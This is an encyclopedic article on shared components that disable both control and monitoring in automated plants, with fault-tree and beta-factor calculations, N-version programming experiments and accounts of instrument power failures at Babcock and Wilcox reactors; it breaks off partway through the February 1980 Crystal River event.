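# Shared dependencies that disable both control and monitoring in automated plants

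## How control and monitoring come to share a component

An automated plant, such as a power station, refinery or waterworks, has equipment that runs the process and equipment that shows people how the process is going. Both often need the same power supply, sensor, cable route, server or data network. A shared dependency is a component or service that two or more functions need, so that losing it affects them together. When control and monitoring share a dependency, one fault can upset the plant, disable the automatic controls and mislead the operators at the same time. Much of the written record comes from nuclear power, because reactor owners must report significant events to their regulator. A similar question now arises for AI agents that run on the same computing service as their monitors.

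### One loop, several things in common

In a tank that must stay half full, a sensor measures the level and sends a signal to a controller. The controller compares that signal with the level the operator has chosen, called the set point, and opens or closes a valve on the inlet pipe. The same signal goes to a display and to an alarm that sounds if the level strays too far from the set point. An operator watches the display, listens for the alarm, and can take manual control of the valve. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same parts in industrial systems generally: sensors, controllers, actuators (the valves, breakers and motors that act on the process) and the screens people use to monitor and adjust the process.

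On a drawing, control and monitoring look like two branches from a common trunk, one leading to the valve and the other to the operator. The simplest example is a shared instrument bus, which supplies power to a group of instruments and controllers. If the sensor, controller and display all depend on one bus, its loss leaves the valve without a valid signal and the operator without a valid reading.

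A sensor can also be the shared component. In reactors built by the American manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, the everyday instruments are called non-nuclear instrumentation (NNI). They measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and they feed both the control room and the integrated control system (ICS), which coordinates the reactor, feedwater and turbine. *Non-Nuclear Instrumentation* (2011), a training chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces where each signal goes. In the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, two transmitters measure pressure over the normal range, and a switch selects one of them. The selected transmitter drives the high- and low-pressure alarms, the relief valve, the spray valve that lowers pressure, the heaters that raise it, and the recorder that operators read.

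Suppose that transmitter drifts upward until it reads 2,400 pounds per square inch while the true pressure is at its normal 2,195. The relief and spray valves open, the heaters cut back, and the true pressure falls. The recorder shows high pressure throughout and the high-pressure alarm sounds, so the valves appear to be responding correctly. The other transmitter sends its reading to the plant computer, where a suspicious operator can check it if the computer is still running.

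Control and monitoring can also fail together because their cables run through the same room. NRC's *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17, "Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants"* (1989) distinguishes functional coupling, where systems share a component or have a physical connection, from spatial coupling, where they share only a location. A fire or burst pipe in a shared room can disable both circuits even if they have no electrical connection. The NRC staff thought spatial coupling might be more significant because it can damage equipment beyond repair, though they judged it less likely in many cases.

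In newer plants the shared component is often a computer. The control center of a pipeline or an electricity grid has a server that collects readings from distant sites, displays them to operators, runs the alarms and can issue commands. Inside a single factory, as NIST describes it, a supervisory controller sends set points to the field controllers and requests data from them over the same network. Blocking that traffic may cause what NIST calls "loss of view and loss of control". O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010), in a study for the NRC, accepted that digital control and instrument systems are typically highly reliable, but warned that their degradation could impair operators' performance enough to jeopardize safety.

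### Functions and failures

The control system is the equipment that automatically adjusts valves, pumps and power in normal operation. Indication means the meters, recorders, screens and alarms that show operators the state of the plant. A protection system is separate equipment that shuts the plant down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. In the nuclear standard from IEEE (1970), the electrical engineers' professional body, the protection system includes everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that carry out these actions. A display that only repeats a reading for the operator does not help generate the signals that trigger those devices.

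All three depend on support systems (electric power, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air), which keep other equipment working but do not act on the process directly. The NRC staff observed in 1989 that designers and reviewers may have given support systems less attention than front-line safety equipment, even though one support system often serves several safety systems as well as ordinary equipment.

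A single failure is one fault together with everything that follows directly from it. If a power supply dies, stops a controller and blanks ten meters, that counts as one failure. This matters because nuclear designers must show that safety systems can survive any single failure. NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* defines only four terms at the outset, and this is one of them. US rules for large aircraft go further. The definition in the Federal Register treats as a single failure any set of occurrences that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other", so anyone who claims that two faults are unrelated must prove it.

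Common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one cause within a short time, though the term "means different things to different people", according to the technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures*. An incident at the Crystal River plant in Florida illustrates how it differs from a single failure with several consequences. NRC's *Plant Transients Induced by Failure of Non-Nuclear Instrumentation Power* (1984) reports that in April 1984 a capacitor failed in one of the plant's two sets of instrument power supplies. The manufacturer had installed a part with the wrong ratings. This was a single failure, but it would have been a common-cause failure if the other set had contained the same wrong part and failed at about the same time. The owner inspected similar supplies for the wrong part.

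Two functions are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Two meters on the same bus are not independent, however far apart they are on the panel. The calculation that follows shows how much their dependence adds to the risk.

### Generic Issue 76

The NRC keeps a list of generic issues, meaning safety questions that may affect many plants at once. One of them states the problem of shared power more completely than most engineering texts do. It dates from 1983, when a review of battery-backed power supplies raised a set of concerns that the agency recorded as Generic Issue 76. As NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Power Interactions* puts them, a fault in one instrument and control power supply could:

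- cause the upset, for example a reactor shutdown, a loss of the main feedwater supply, or a leak of coolant through a relief valve that has failed open;
- defeat some of the emergency equipment that should deal with that upset, including systems that cool the core and the containment building;
- blind or partly blind the operators to the state of the plant.

A plant can usually absorb any one of these failures. A combination is harder to handle because each layer of defense normally makes up for a gap in another. When an emergency pump fails to start automatically, an operator can start it by hand, but only if the readings show that the plant needs it. A fault that both stops the pump and cuts off the readings therefore also removes this manual backup.

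Control and safety equipment can depend on the same power supply even when an isolating device separates them. The NRC staff described plants in which ordinary control equipment draws power, through a breaker or transformer, from a bus that also serves safety equipment. The device protects the bus from a short circuit in the control equipment, but it does not protect the control equipment from a failure of the bus. When the bus fails, the control equipment stops and the upset begins, and the safety equipment on that bus has also lost power.

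The NRC's risk estimate would have made Generic Issue 76 a medium priority. The agency still dropped it as a separate issue because it reasoned that examinations of individual plants would address the concern more directly.

That estimate deserves some caution. It was based on event reports from 1984 to 1990, which gave a rate of 0.06 per reactor-year for direct-current power failures followed by a reactor shutdown, or about one every 17 years at a given reactor. The assumptions that the NRC lists cover batteries, the recovery of alternating-current power, relief valves and pump seals, but not which instruments the operators could still read. The analysis also concentrated on direct current, and the agency acknowledged that including the alternating-current supplies would tend to raise the priority. However, operators had typically recovered quickly from the actual events.

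### Four ways it can turn out

A shared component does not always take everything with it, and what the operators can do depends heavily on what remains.

A control system can fail while operators still have enough accurate indication to manage the failure. At Crystal River in 1984, the wrong capacitor sent false signals to the integrated control system, which rapidly cut the feedwater to one steam generator. The coolant overheated, and the reactor shut down on high pressure. Some meters were also wrong, but according to the NRC notice, operators spotted the erroneous readings immediately and used the other set of instruments, which had its own power supply.

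Control can also continue after the displays fail. Many field devices on pipelines and power grids have local programming that, according to NIST, lets them act without direct instructions from the control center. If the link to the center fails, they can keep regulating pressure or opening breakers while the operators' screens stop updating. This is tolerable as long as the last set points suit the conditions, but the operators have lost their usual means of telling when they no longer do.

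Control and monitoring can fail together when they share a power supply. This happened at Crystal River on February 26, 1980, a few months after a similar loss at the Oconee station in South Carolina. A short circuit brought down a 24-volt instrument supply, and the plant lost control signals and much of the control room's indication at once. NRC's *Partial Loss of Non-Nuclear Instrument System Power Supply During Operation* reports that the upset was moving the plant so far from its usual state that operators doubted even the instruments that still worked. Working instruments are of limited use when operators have just seen others fail and cannot tell which to believe.

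The last possibility is that an indication looks normal but is false. On December 8, 1991, again at Crystal River, the actuator on a pressurizer spray valve failed. An NRC team found that the valve had stayed partly open while its position lights showed it closed. Pressure fell slowly until the reactor shut down. No power supply had failed, and the lights gave the operators no reason to suspect the valve. Aviation regulators use the term "latent failure" for a fault that neither the crew nor the maintenance staff can see.

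### The meter that stops in the middle

An instrument can lose its signal and still show a plausible reading. Where the signal ranges from a negative voltage to a positive one, zero volts represents the middle of the range, so a meter that loses its signal rests at mid-scale. This failure is harder to recognize than a dark screen or a needle below zero, because mid-scale can also be a correct reading.

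A pressurizer level meter frozen at mid-scale can show a reading close to the normal level. In the plant that the NRC manual describes, the level transmitters cover 0 to 400 inches, so the frozen meter would read 200 inches. The level should be 180 inches at no load and 220 inches through most of the power range.

The failure is worse if the controller is still using the same frozen signal. With the set point at 220 inches and the signal stuck at 200, the controller registers a shortfall of 20 inches and opens the valve that adds water. It responds to how long a shortfall lasts as well as to its size, so it keeps opening the valve while the real level climbs. The main high-level alarms use the same signal, so they stay silent. The only remaining check is the second transmitter, whose reading goes to the plant computer.

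Mid-scale readings can also lead operators to overestimate a failure. At Rancho Seco, a Babcock and Wilcox plant in California, part of the instrument power failed for about four minutes on March 19, 1984, while the crew was dealing with the aftermath of an explosion and fire at the generator. So many instruments went to mid-scale, and so many cabinet lights appeared to be off, that the operators thought they had lost all instrument power. They followed the procedure for a complete loss and started emergency injection by hand. According to the NRC notice, the pumps raised the coolant pressure and a safety valve opened early twice, reseating each time. If the failed meters had all gone dark instead, the crew could at least have counted the instruments they had lost.

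Designers had tended to assume that equipment would fail completely. The NRC staff found that engineers had expected the power supply to one reactor shutdown system to fail safe, with its voltage dropping to zero, and for a time nobody analyzed what would happen if the voltage were too low or too high.

### Why designers share, and where they stopped

*Resetting Protection System Complexity* (2019) dates combined control and monitoring boards in power plants and substations to the 1920s. Sharing was mostly sensible, because every extra sensor needs a pipe penetration, a cable, a power source and someone to calibrate it. Communication channels are shared for similar reasons. NIST notes that a separate channel to each remote site is functionally the simplest arrangement but can be expensive, and that sharing reduces the number of channels needed but is somewhat less efficient and more complex.

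Showing operators the same reading that the controller uses also makes automatic actions easier to understand, as long as the reading is correct. Two separate sensors will give slightly different readings, and an operator who sees 2,210 while the controller acts on 2,190 cannot easily tell why the heaters have come on.

The need for coordination also leads control and monitoring to share components. The integrated control system divides feedwater between two steam generators according to the coolant flow through each loop, and it reduces the plant's electrical output if total flow drops. To do this, it must collect many measurements in one place, and sending them from there to the control room takes little extra work.

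Protection systems, by contrast, were designed to be separate from other instruments. The NRC regulations incorporate protection-system criteria going back to a proposed IEEE standard of 1968. In the Babcock and Wilcox design, each coolant loop has six flow transmitters, four for the reactor protection system and two for the non-nuclear instruments. The hot pipes also have temperature detectors reserved for protection. Readings that pass from the plant's essential instruments to the ordinary ones go through optical isolators, which carry the signal as light and so leave no electrical path for a fault. The separation is still incomplete, because all six flow transmitters take their pressure from taps on the same flow tube.

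Ordinary control and indication got no such treatment because the safety case did not depend on them. NRC's *Safety Implications of Control Systems* says the agency does not rely on ordinary control systems to perform any safety function during or after an accident. If they failed, the protection system would shut the reactor down. That reasoning holds for the automatic shutdown but is weaker for the hours afterward, when operators must cool the plant using whatever instruments they have. Those instruments may share a supply with the controls that have just failed.

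In a May 1981 letter to the NRC's chairman, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for higher priority and more resources for the safety of control systems, an issue the staff had first listed in 1978 (ACRS 1981). The NRC closed the issue in 1989 with new requirements, but did not include separate power for control and indication. The requirements covered overfilled reactor vessels and steam generators, steam generators boiling dry, periodic checks of the equipment that prevents these, and emergency procedures for small leaks.

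Even the separation of protection from control is being reconsidered in electrical substations. WECC's *SPCWG 61850 Whitepaper Update* (2025), a presentation from the organization overseeing grid reliability in western North America, describes substations in which protection and control run as software on interconnected computing platforms, with some of the software on ordinary server hardware. It lists these designs, "with caution", as in trial or coming soon.

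## Calculating the risk of a shared component

Whether a plant should accept a shared power supply or pay for a second one depends partly on how often it would lose control and monitoring together. Reliability engineers estimate this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the loss they want to avoid and works back to the failures that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the NRC, describes the method. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and the harder part is deciding which failures to include.

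### Fault trees and cut sets

The top of the fault tree is the loss under study, here the loss of control and monitoring at the same time. The analyst places gates below it. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything beneath it has failed, and an OR gate passes it upward if anything beneath it has. An AND gate joins control and monitoring because the plant must lose both. Each of them has its own OR gate, because the plant loses control if either the controller or its power supply fails, and loses monitoring if either the monitoring system or its power supply fails.

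Let C be a breakdown of the controller and M a breakdown of the monitor, which stands here for whatever watches the process, such as a display and its alarms. Let S be the loss of the one supply that feeds them both. The tree then reads:

(C or S) and (M or S)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: C with M, C with S, S with M, and S with itself, which is just S. Each is a cut set, a set of failures that together produce the loss at the top. C with S and S with M each include an unnecessary failure, because failure of the shared supply (S) is enough to produce the loss. Removing those two leaves C with M, and S alone. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that produce the loss.

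That result depends on the analyst recognizing that the controller and the monitor share a power supply. Suppose the wiring diagram for the control cabinet identifies the supply by panel and breaker number, while the diagram for the displays labels it only "instrument power". An analyst may then enter two separate events, S1 and S2. Every cut set would contain two failures, so the tree would appear to have no single point of failure, and the later arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

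### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. Suppose the controller's own faults put it out of action for 0.001 of the time, or about nine hours a year. Engineers call this fraction its unavailability. The monitor's own faults give it the same unavailability. If the two are independent, the chance that both are out of action at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about half a minute a year.

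Now let both draw power from one supply with an unavailability of 0.0001, a tenth of theirs. Adding the two minimal cut sets gives:

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

This is roughly 100 times the independent figure. (Adding cut sets slightly overstates the total, because they can occur together, but at probabilities this small the error is negligible.)

The shared supply barely affects the maintenance record of either machine. It raises the unavailability of each from 0.001 to 0.0011, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a bad year. An engineer who multiplied the two measured figures would get 0.0000012 and wrongly conclude that a joint loss was scarcely more likely than before. To find the dependence, the engineer has to check how often the monitor is down while the controller is down, which in this example is about 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.11 percent over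 the whole year.

A common remedy is a backup supply that takes over automatically. Suppose the automatic transfer fails once in 20 demands, and one fifth of supply losses are load-side faults, meaning faults in the equipment that the supply feeds, such as short circuits. The backup does not help with these because it feeds the same faulty equipment, so they contribute 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002. The other four fifths of supply losses do harm only when the transfer fails, which contributes 0.0001 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.000004. With the 0.000001 for separate breakdowns, the joint loss is still about 0.000025. Load-side faults and failed transfers have both happened at real reactors, as the next section describes.

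Load-side faults make up most of the remaining risk, so a better transfer switch would achieve little. Cutting its failures from one in 20 to one in 100 would bring the total down only to about 0.000022. Fuses that isolate a short circuit before it pulls down the whole bus would help more.

Separating the supplies would help far more than either. If the monitor had its own supply of the same quality, and neither supply had a backup, the joint loss would be 0.0011 × 0.0011, or about 0.0000012. This figure assumes the two supplies are independent, but they may well draw on the same battery or switchgear upstream.

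| Arrangement (illustrative) | Joint loss | Average time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, ignoring power supplies | 0.000001 | 32 seconds |
| One shared supply | 0.000101 | 53 minutes |
| One shared supply with a backup | 0.000025 | 13 minutes |
| Two independent supplies, no backup | 0.0000012 | 38 seconds |

These yearly averages can mislead. An unavailability of 0.0001 might mean a five-hour outage about every six years, and the loss of the supply might itself upset the plant, as in the NRC's Generic Issue 76. Operators would then lose the readings when they needed them.

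Even with a correct unavailability figure, an analyst who treats the upset and the loss of readings as independent events can greatly understate the risk. Take the shared supply with a backup, which has an unavailability of 0.000025, and suppose the plant has one upset a year from other causes. Multiplying the two figures gives one upset with both control and monitoring down every 40,000 years. But if supply outages last five hours, they begin about 0.18 times a year, and about a quarter of them get past the backup. If each of those upsets the plant, it will have an upset without control or monitoring about once in 24 years.

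### The beta factor

A fault tree can include a shared power supply because it is a single part that an analyst can draw. Other causes disable several components without acting through any single part. Two controllers may contain the same design error, one technician may miscalibrate both, or heat may damage everything in a cabinet.

The beta-factor model represents such causes with a single number. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, introduced it in the mid-1970s. The NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists that study as the first guideline on modeling these failures. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues later wrote a fuller guide for the NRC and the electricity industry, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989).

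The model takes two similar components, each with total unavailability Q. A fraction β of that unavailability comes from causes that disable both, and the remainder comes from faults that strike each one separately. The chance of finding both out of action is then:

joint loss ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With β = 0.1 and Q = 0.001, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, for a total of about 0.000101. Assuming independence would again give 0.000001.

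Almost all of the total comes from the first term, as it does for any β well above 0.001. The result therefore depends heavily on β, which engineers seldom know well. If β were 0.01, the joint loss would fall to about 0.000011. Halving Q by using better components cuts the second term to a quarter but the first only to a half, so the total falls by only about half.

The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, uses the same model, and its Part 6 offers a scoring method for estimating β. The method gives credit for diagnostic tests because they can catch one failure before another follows. For example, if heat will eventually damage two circuits but reaches one first, a test that detects the first failure gives staff time to act before the second. However, because the method is meant for electronic systems in general, it will not reveal that two particular cabinets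 share a fuse.

Nuclear analysts apply common-cause factors to groups of components they consider likely to fail together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the members of such a group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two identical pumps fit this description much better than a valve controller and an operator's screen do, so a β taken from pump data is little help in estimating the risk that the controller and screen will fail together. In the same report, the NRC also warns that modeling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

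When analysts can name a shared component, such as a power supply, a sensor or a cooling fan, and estimate how often it fails, they should include it in the fault tree. Doing so also shows which change would remove the problem. They usually reserve β for causes they cannot model separately, such as common design errors and maintenance mistakes.

Including the same cause in both β and the fault tree counts it twice. Suppose β = 0.1 is estimated from plant records that include losses of the shared supply. Adding the supply to the tree as well adds 0.0001 to the 0.0001 from βQ, so the calculated joint loss is about 0.0002, twice what it should be. The sum is correct only if the supply losses are first removed from the data used to estimate β.

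The two methods complement each other when used with that care. In the worked example, two separate supplies reduced the joint loss to 0.0000012, assuming they were independent. Applying β = 0.1 raises it to about 0.000011, which is roughly nine times the figure for independent supplies but still less than half the figure for a shared supply with a backup.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

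Separately written programs allow an unusually clean test of whether failures are independent, because the programs need not share hardware. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

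*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

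Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. They compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation if the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes.

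Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only about 127 inputs would have caused joint failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

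Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all 323 of those inputs. If their failures were independent, one would expect the two to fail together less than once in the whole experiment, given their separate failure rates.

The students had often made mistakes in the same parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. They later found that two versions could fail on the same input even when their faults were in seemingly unrelated parts of the program.

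The experiment drew sustained criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and from several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. The critics said that the student programmers had worked without proper development standards, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

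Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because voting compares outputs, and different faults can produce wrong outputs for the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested its programs for independent failure. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. On program quality, they noted that their versions failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published.

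The reply gives one side of a bitter argument, but it is persuasive on the statistical point. Testing whether programs fail independently requires counting how often their failures coincide, and the critics had not published that count. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, did report it, using 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson say that this study reached the same conclusion as theirs, and that one of their critics took part in it. The objection about development standards is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for life-critical software, and said that nobody had data showing whether stricter ones would reduce coincident failures.

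Redundancy was still well worth having in the experiment. A single version failed on average on about 7 in 10,000 inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement of some seventeen times. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million if the versions had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

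AI-written programs also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students and found 429 coincident failures where independence predicted 115, although voting again helped. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among AI-written versions delivered less than half the gain it would if the versions failed independently.

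Separate power and separate computers do not make a plant's controller and monitor independent. If their programmers worked from the same description of the process, both programs may mishandle the same unusual condition. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk in a given plant, because Knight and Leveson studied small programs for one problem and warned that their result might not extend to others.

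Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. US aviation practice, for example, allows critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by waiting for failures.

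### Undrawn dependencies and false readings

A fault tree contains only what the analyst puts in it. If the analyst in the worked example had not known about the shared supply, the tree would have given 0.000001, and the number would not have looked wrong. Wiring diagrams are not enough to prevent this error, because some dependencies are not electrical. A tree based on the cabling alone would show the six flow transmitters on a Babcock and Wilcox coolant loop as independent, although they share a flow tube.

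β offers some protection, since it allows for causes that nobody has named. But it rests on past failures of other equipment, and an undrawn dependency may be peculiar to one plant. If one fuse feeds both the controller and the monitor, the true β for loss of power is close to 1, whatever the industry average may be. Finding such a fuse takes inspection and testing, and a larger allowance in the calculation is a poor substitute.

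Human responses are hard to include even in a complete tree. In the worked example the monitor either works or does not, but a meter frozen at mid-scale is in neither state. An analyst can add "the monitor shows a false value" as a further event, but must then estimate the probability that the crew will believe the value and act on it. That probability depends on their training, on what the other instruments show and on whether they have just seen some of those instruments fail.

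How the screens fail can matter as much as the choice of power supply. Suppose, for illustration, that operators bring the plant under control nine times out of ten when the screens go dark, but only five times out of ten when they freeze on believable values. The probability of losing control and monitoring together is 0.000025 in both cases, but frozen screens would lead to five times as many accidents.

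## Instrument power failures at Rancho Seco, Oconee and Crystal River

Between 1978 and 1985, four power failures at Babcock and Wilcox reactors disabled automatic control and at least some of the operators' instruments at the same time. Two happened at Rancho Seco, one at Oconee and one at Crystal River. None damaged a reactor core, though two NRC analysts later concluded that the first easily could have. The effects varied a great deal depending on which supply failed and what the equipment did without it, although the fault tree in the worked example treats the loss of a shared supply as a single event.

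### How the instruments and the control system fit together

At these plants, hot coolant flows from the reactor through the tubes of two steam generators, where it boils feedwater into steam for the turbine. The coolant's temperature stays steady only if the steam carries heat away as fast as the reactor produces it. If the feedwater stops, the coolant heats up and its pressure rises. If too much cold feedwater enters, or too much steam escapes, the coolant cools, shrinks and loses pressure. Auxiliary feedwater pumps take over when the main pumps fail.

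The integrated control system (ICS) keeps this balance. Babcock and Wilcox first used it in fossil-fueled power stations and later adapted it for reactors. The NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco*, the 1986 report of an investigation team, describes how the ICS responds when the grid needs more power. It sends the new demand to the turbine, reactor and feedwater controls simultaneously. It also temporarily lowers its set point for steam pressure, so the turbine valves open further and output rises immediately, using energy stored in the steam generators. The reactor and feedwater then catch up and replace that energy.

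The links that make this response fast can also spread a fault. If reactor power and feedwater flow drift too far apart, for example, the part of the ICS that controls one sends a correcting signal to the part that controls the other. A false measurement of either can therefore change both. Plants built by Westinghouse and General Electric instead use electrically separate controllers to control steam flow to the turbine, match feedwater to steam, and hold reactor power steady. When one fails, the others keep working and tend to steady the plant.

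It is less clear that the ICS put more strain on the protection systems than other designs did. In a 1979 analysis, Babcock and Wilcox attributed 101 of 310 reactor shutdowns at its plants to problems associated with the ICS. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed that analysis for the NRC and criticized its narrow scope, but found no evidence that the ICS challenged protection systems more often or more severely than other control systems of similar scope.

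The ICS gets its measurements from the non-nuclear instrumentation (NNI), which has two parts, X and Y, with separate direct-current supplies. Barnero and Rowsome (1980), in *Single Failure Potentially Leading to Core Damage*, an internal NRC memo, distinguished two kinds of power failure. In one, the ICS still has power but acts on false signals from the NNI. In the other, the ICS loses its own power, and the equipment it controls moves to the position it takes without a signal.

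At Rancho Seco that position was usually half open. The ICS controlled the main valves with a signal between minus 10 volts (fully closed) and plus 10 volts (fully open), so a dead circuit, at zero volts, signaled half open. The designers had expected half-open valves to upset the plant less than fully open or fully closed ones.

The NNI and the ICS each had a power-supply monitor, a module that measured the voltage on their 24-volt buses and switched off the incoming power if the voltage fell too low. The designers chose this because nobody could predict how the equipment would behave at low voltage, and they thought they understood a complete loss of power better. When technicians at Rancho Seco later lowered the ICS voltage to 21.8 volts, its relays did behave erratically, switching on and off about once a second. But the monitor also turned a fault on one bus into the loss of every supply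 it controlled, as happened in three of the four events.

### The dropped light bulb

On March 20, 1978, Rancho Seco was running at 70 percent power when an operator changing a light in a push button dropped a bulb into the open socket. The bulb short-circuited the NNI-Y supply, which lacked adequate fuses. The monitor tripped, and NNI-Y lost all its direct-current power. NRC's *Reactor Cooldown Rate Exceeds Limit Following Reactor Trip at Rancho Seco* estimates that the loss affected about two thirds of all NNI signals. False readings went to both the control room and the ICS.

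The ICS still had power and responded to the false readings by cutting main feedwater to zero. The reactor shut down on high pressure. An auxiliary feedwater pump started automatically, but the ICS also controlled the valves on that line, and a false level reading kept them closed. Both steam generators were dry within nine minutes.

The false level signal for one steam generator then happened to drift downward. When it fell below the point at which the ICS adds water, the auxiliary feedwater valve opened. The cold water lowered the coolant pressure below 1,600 pounds per square inch (psi), the limit at which the protection system starts emergency equipment. The protection system then opened bypass valves around the auxiliary feedwater valves, and both steam generators filled.

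The operators had gone from too little water to too much. Without reliable instruments, they kept the auxiliary feedwater running. They used the remaining pressurizer level and pressure readings to control the coolant pressure by adjusting the emergency injection pumps. NNI-Y power returned 70 minutes after the reactor shutdown. By then water had entered the steam pipes and the coolant had cooled to 285°F.

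The two NRC accounts differ on how quickly the plant cooled. The NRC summary gives a rate of 300°F per hour, while the NRC team's 1986 report gives 300°F in 80 minutes, an average of 225°F per hour. Both rates are more than double the normal limit of 100°F per hour, which protects the reactor vessel because thick steel is more likely to crack when it cools quickly under high pressure.

Barnero and Rowsome reviewed the event two years later and concluded that it could have damaged the core without any further equipment failure. If the level signal had not drifted low, the steam generators would have stayed dry. Decay heat, which fuel keeps producing after shutdown, would have boiled the coolant away through the pressurizer's safety valves. The two instruments the operators later said they had trusted would have shown slightly high coolant pressure and a high pressurizer level, neither of which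 suggests a shortage of water. High pressure or radiation in the containment building would eventually have started the emergency pumps, but not necessarily in time.

This conclusion depends on a judgment about what the crew would have done. An operator could have ended the danger at any time by opening the auxiliary feedwater valves by hand, but would have had to do so while the instruments indicated that the steam generators contained water. Barnero and Rowsome thought it "quite plausible" that nobody would have done so in 1978. They considered a repeat in 1980 very unlikely to damage the core, partly because the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Babcock and Wilcox plant in Pennsylvania, had taught operators that a high pressurizer level does not prove that the core is safely cooled.

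Rancho Seco's owner redesigned the light sockets, fitted better fuses, added instruments that did not depend on the NNI, and trained operators to handle its loss. It made no similar changes to the ICS supply, whose design was much the same.

### Two failures in 1979

On January 5, 1979, a technician modifying the ICS at Rancho Seco accidentally shorted it to ground, and the monitor cut off its 24-volt power. The feedwater valves moved to half open, the coolant heated up and the reactor shut down. The plant then cooled by about 120°F in 15 minutes. A separate switch error left the operators with no indication that one channel of the emergency equipment had started. Apart from that error, the sequence closely resembled the more serious event of December 1985.

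At Oconee Unit 3, on November 10, 1979, the upset came before the power failure. The plant was at full power when the condensate pumps, which supply the main feedwater pumps, stopped at 3:16 p.m. A technician working on a level control had apparently tripped them. Feedwater flow fell, and the reactor shut down at 3:16:57. Eighteen seconds later, fuses blew in an inverter, a device that converts direct current to alternating current, which fed the whole ICS and one channel of the NNI. The loads did not transfer automatically to another source, as they should have.

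According to NRC's *Loss of Non-Class-1-E Instrumentation and Control Power System Bus During Operation* (1979), the operators lost every meter and recorder for the reactor coolant system except one wide-range pressure recorder. They also lost most of the readings for the steam and feedwater side, while the valves under ICS control moved to their unpowered positions. The operators could have seen a rapid loss of pressure on the surviving recorder, but without a temperature reading they could not tell how close the coolant was to boiling.

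After about three minutes, an operator reached the equipment room and switched to the other source by hand. This worked because the fault was in the supply and the equipment it fed was undamaged. The outage was short, but it began within seconds of a reactor shutdown, when decay heat is highest. In response, the NRC issued Bulletin 79-27, which told plants to review power supplies of this kind.

### Crystal River, February 1980

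Three months later, a load-side fault caused a longer outage at Crystal River, where the reactor was at full power. The fault was in an NNI circuit card that supplied the meter showing how close the coolant was to boiling. The card sat crookedly in its slot, and two of its connectors had bent until they touched. At 2:23:21 p.m. on February 26, 1980, they shorted the plus 24-volt bus of NNI-X, and within half a second the monitor had switched off all of that system's supplies.

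The reactor shut down 14 seconds later. In those 14 seconds, according to the timeline in the NRC notice, the failed signals had several effects:

- The pressurizer's relief valve opened. The loss of the minus 24-volt supply then prevented its circuit from resetting, so the valve stayed open as the pressure fell.
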